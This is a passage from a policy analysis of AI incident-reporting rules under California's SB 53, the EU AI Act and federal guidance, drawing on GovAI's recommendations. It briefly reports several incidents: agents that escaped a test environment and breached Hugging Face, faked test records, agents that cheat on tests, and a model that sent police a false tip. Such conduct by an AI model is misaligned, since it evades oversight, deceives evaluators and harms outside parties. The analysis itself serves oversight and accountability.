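To make the chatbot's mistake reportable, California would need a law covering ordinary errors that injure people, closer to the EU's definition of a serious incident. The legislature could not cover it by redrafting these categories.

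### Models that are still inside the company

SB 53 covers a frontier model from the start of training, so widening its list of reportable events would be enough to bring in most accidents with unreleased models. But a wider list of harms in the AI Act might still miss laboratory accidents, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

GovAI wants reporting rules to include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The main reason, given by Arnold and Llerena, is that developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers have. As companies use these models to speed up their own research, the gap between what they know and what governments know may grow.

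European officials could try to narrow the gap without changing the Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls for interpreting the rules for models according to their purpose and for strengthening incentives to report voluntarily. Besides the RubyGems incident, it cites the June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it reported that breach to the AI Office.

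Interpreting the law by its purpose is quicker than amending it, but it is a weak basis for a fine because a company could point to the exemption and say it had followed the text. The Commission could use such an interpretation to encourage reports now and still ask legislators to settle the matter.

The best argument against extending reporting duties to tests is that companies might run fewer of them, which is also the reasoning behind SB 53's exception for evaluations. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if duties apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, it could skip the assessment or do it badly. They suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

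The loss-of-control wording above would also help. A developer would not have to report a model that breaks into a practice server during a test, since that is its assigned task, but would have to report one that leaves the practice network.

Secrecy is another concern, because a report on an unreleased model might describe hacking abilities that no outsider knows about, and each agency that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but object to state laws that limit the sharing of internal-use assessments, because the federal government is often better placed to judge national security risks. A state could send the full assessment to the few federal officials who need it and give everyone else a general account.

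### Fuller reports and outside investigators

SB 53's four fields would have told California very little about the breach. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer:

- how hard it was to escape the test environment, and what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how the models and their safeguards differed from the public versions
- how long the company took to detect the breach, stop it and warn those affected
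- whether similar incidents had happened before
- when testing would restart, and with what new safeguards

The fourth question might have been the most revealing in July, because OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the attack.

Companies cannot answer such questions if they have deleted the evidence. GovAI therefore wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. The federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before systems resume work.

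METR and Redwood found the faked test records only because OpenAI let them look, which is the main argument for giving outside investigators a right of access. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, with follow-up checks that companies had fixed the failures and that the lessons had reached the rest of the industry. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often learn what to ask only after a serious event.

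Both would cost money and staff time, and a company would have to open some of its most valuable systems to outsiders. A good compromise is to match the burden to the event. Arnold and Llerena say that light reporting requirements, like those in all the state laws, can cover a wide range of events, and that narrower categories can trigger more onerous disclosures. Under the new wordings, for example, the visa applications would need a report of a page or two, and the breach of Hugging Face would bring in investigators.

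Liability is harder to deal with because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to other engineers. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and honest reports.

A safe harbour would have to cover more than SB 53's penalties to matter much. SB 53 penalises companies for failing to report an incident, whereas OpenAI is being sued under other laws over the incidents themselves. Stopping the Attorney General from using reports in such a lawsuit would be valuable to companies, but it would make it harder to hold them to account. The safe harbour could protect only what a company reports on time and exclude anything it conceals or misstates. A pilot would show whether this was enough to make companies more open.

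### Forty-eight hours or 15 days

A 48-hour deadline in California would be shorter than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. In the invented robot-arm case, the report to California would be due on 10 March 2027, one day before the reports to the other two states and 13 days earlier than under the current law.

The 48-hour deadline would mostly affect incidents that are over or not immediately dangerous, because SB 53's 24-hour rule already covers imminent danger. Speed matters less for those incidents, although faster reports could still help officials warn others, preserve evidence and ask questions while staff remember what happened.

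Arnold and Llerena want more reporting overall, but they do not want every report to be fast. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines so that engineers can concentrate on containing the damage. Where fast reporting would interfere with that work, a simple notice could come first and a thorough report later. The two positions are compatible if California asks for only a few sentences within 48 hours, rather than a root cause analysis, which would be mostly guesswork that early.

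The reporting trigger also needs to be simple. A company can decide within 48 hours whether its agent left a test environment, but perhaps not whether a deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition would therefore have to change along with the deadline.

A shorter deadline can do little by itself, as a case from Philadelphia shows. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the city's police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Police criticised the delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 48-hour deadline that started on discovery would have shortened the delay by a few days at most. Finding the tip in July would have required better monitoring, which is the stronger reason to take up OpenAI's August proposal.

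### Who can change the definition

At present, only the California Legislature can change what counts as a critical safety incident. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update only the definition of a "large developer". The enacted law does not include that power.

Arnold and Llerena recommend a narrow rulemaking power over incident reporting and reporting on the use of nonpublic models. They expect some kinds of events to become less important once people understand them well, so an agency could use the power to remove reporting requirements as well as add them. If developers were filing 50 nearly identical reports a month about agents that cheat on tests, officials could ask for a monthly count instead.

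Critics could fairly worry that an agency would keep adding to the list, leaving companies unsure of their duties from year to year. AEI argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This is a reason to avoid detailed instructions on how to build AI, but it could equally support an adjustable reporting list, since a fixed list is also a rule that can become outdated.

The legislature could limit the power by setting the purpose of the reports in law, requiring public consultation and giving the agency no control over penalties. A lack of expertise may be a bigger obstacle, because Cal OES would need more technical staff to write good rules about new categories.

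### State rules and a federal rule

Supporters of a single federal rule can point to the deadlines. If California adopts 48 hours, a developer that operates nationwide will face at least two deadlines and three recipients for one incident. This burden is smaller than it may seem while the definitions are nearly identical, because the company can send everyone the same short report by the earliest deadline. It would grow if California widened its definition and the other states did not. The developer would then have to report the visa applications to California while its own lawyers worked out whether New York also required a report.

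There is also a substantive case for giving the federal government this role. Arnold and Llerena say that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. A federal agency could warn every power company in the country about a dangerous agent, which Cal OES could not easily do.

The federal government is building part of a reporting system. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October 2026, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. As Hoefer describes it, Michael's process would cover breaches and hacks generally, while the three agencies' guidance covers models that cross their own limits. But the guidance is voluntary, and no federal statute yet requires developers to report incidents.

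SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a substantially equivalent federal standard in place of its own. If California widened its duties, the federal standard would have to be wider too before companies could switch to it. The October guidance covers more events than SB 53 because it includes those that cause no harm, but its voluntary channels for sharing information are probably not equivalent to a duty to report.

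Newsom wants Congress and the president to adopt California's framework, or at least to use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal floor would let states demand more, so the deadlines could still differ. A ceiling would end those differences by stopping states from going further, but that would not be worth it if Congress made injury the trigger for reporting.

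California may act first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, has urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.
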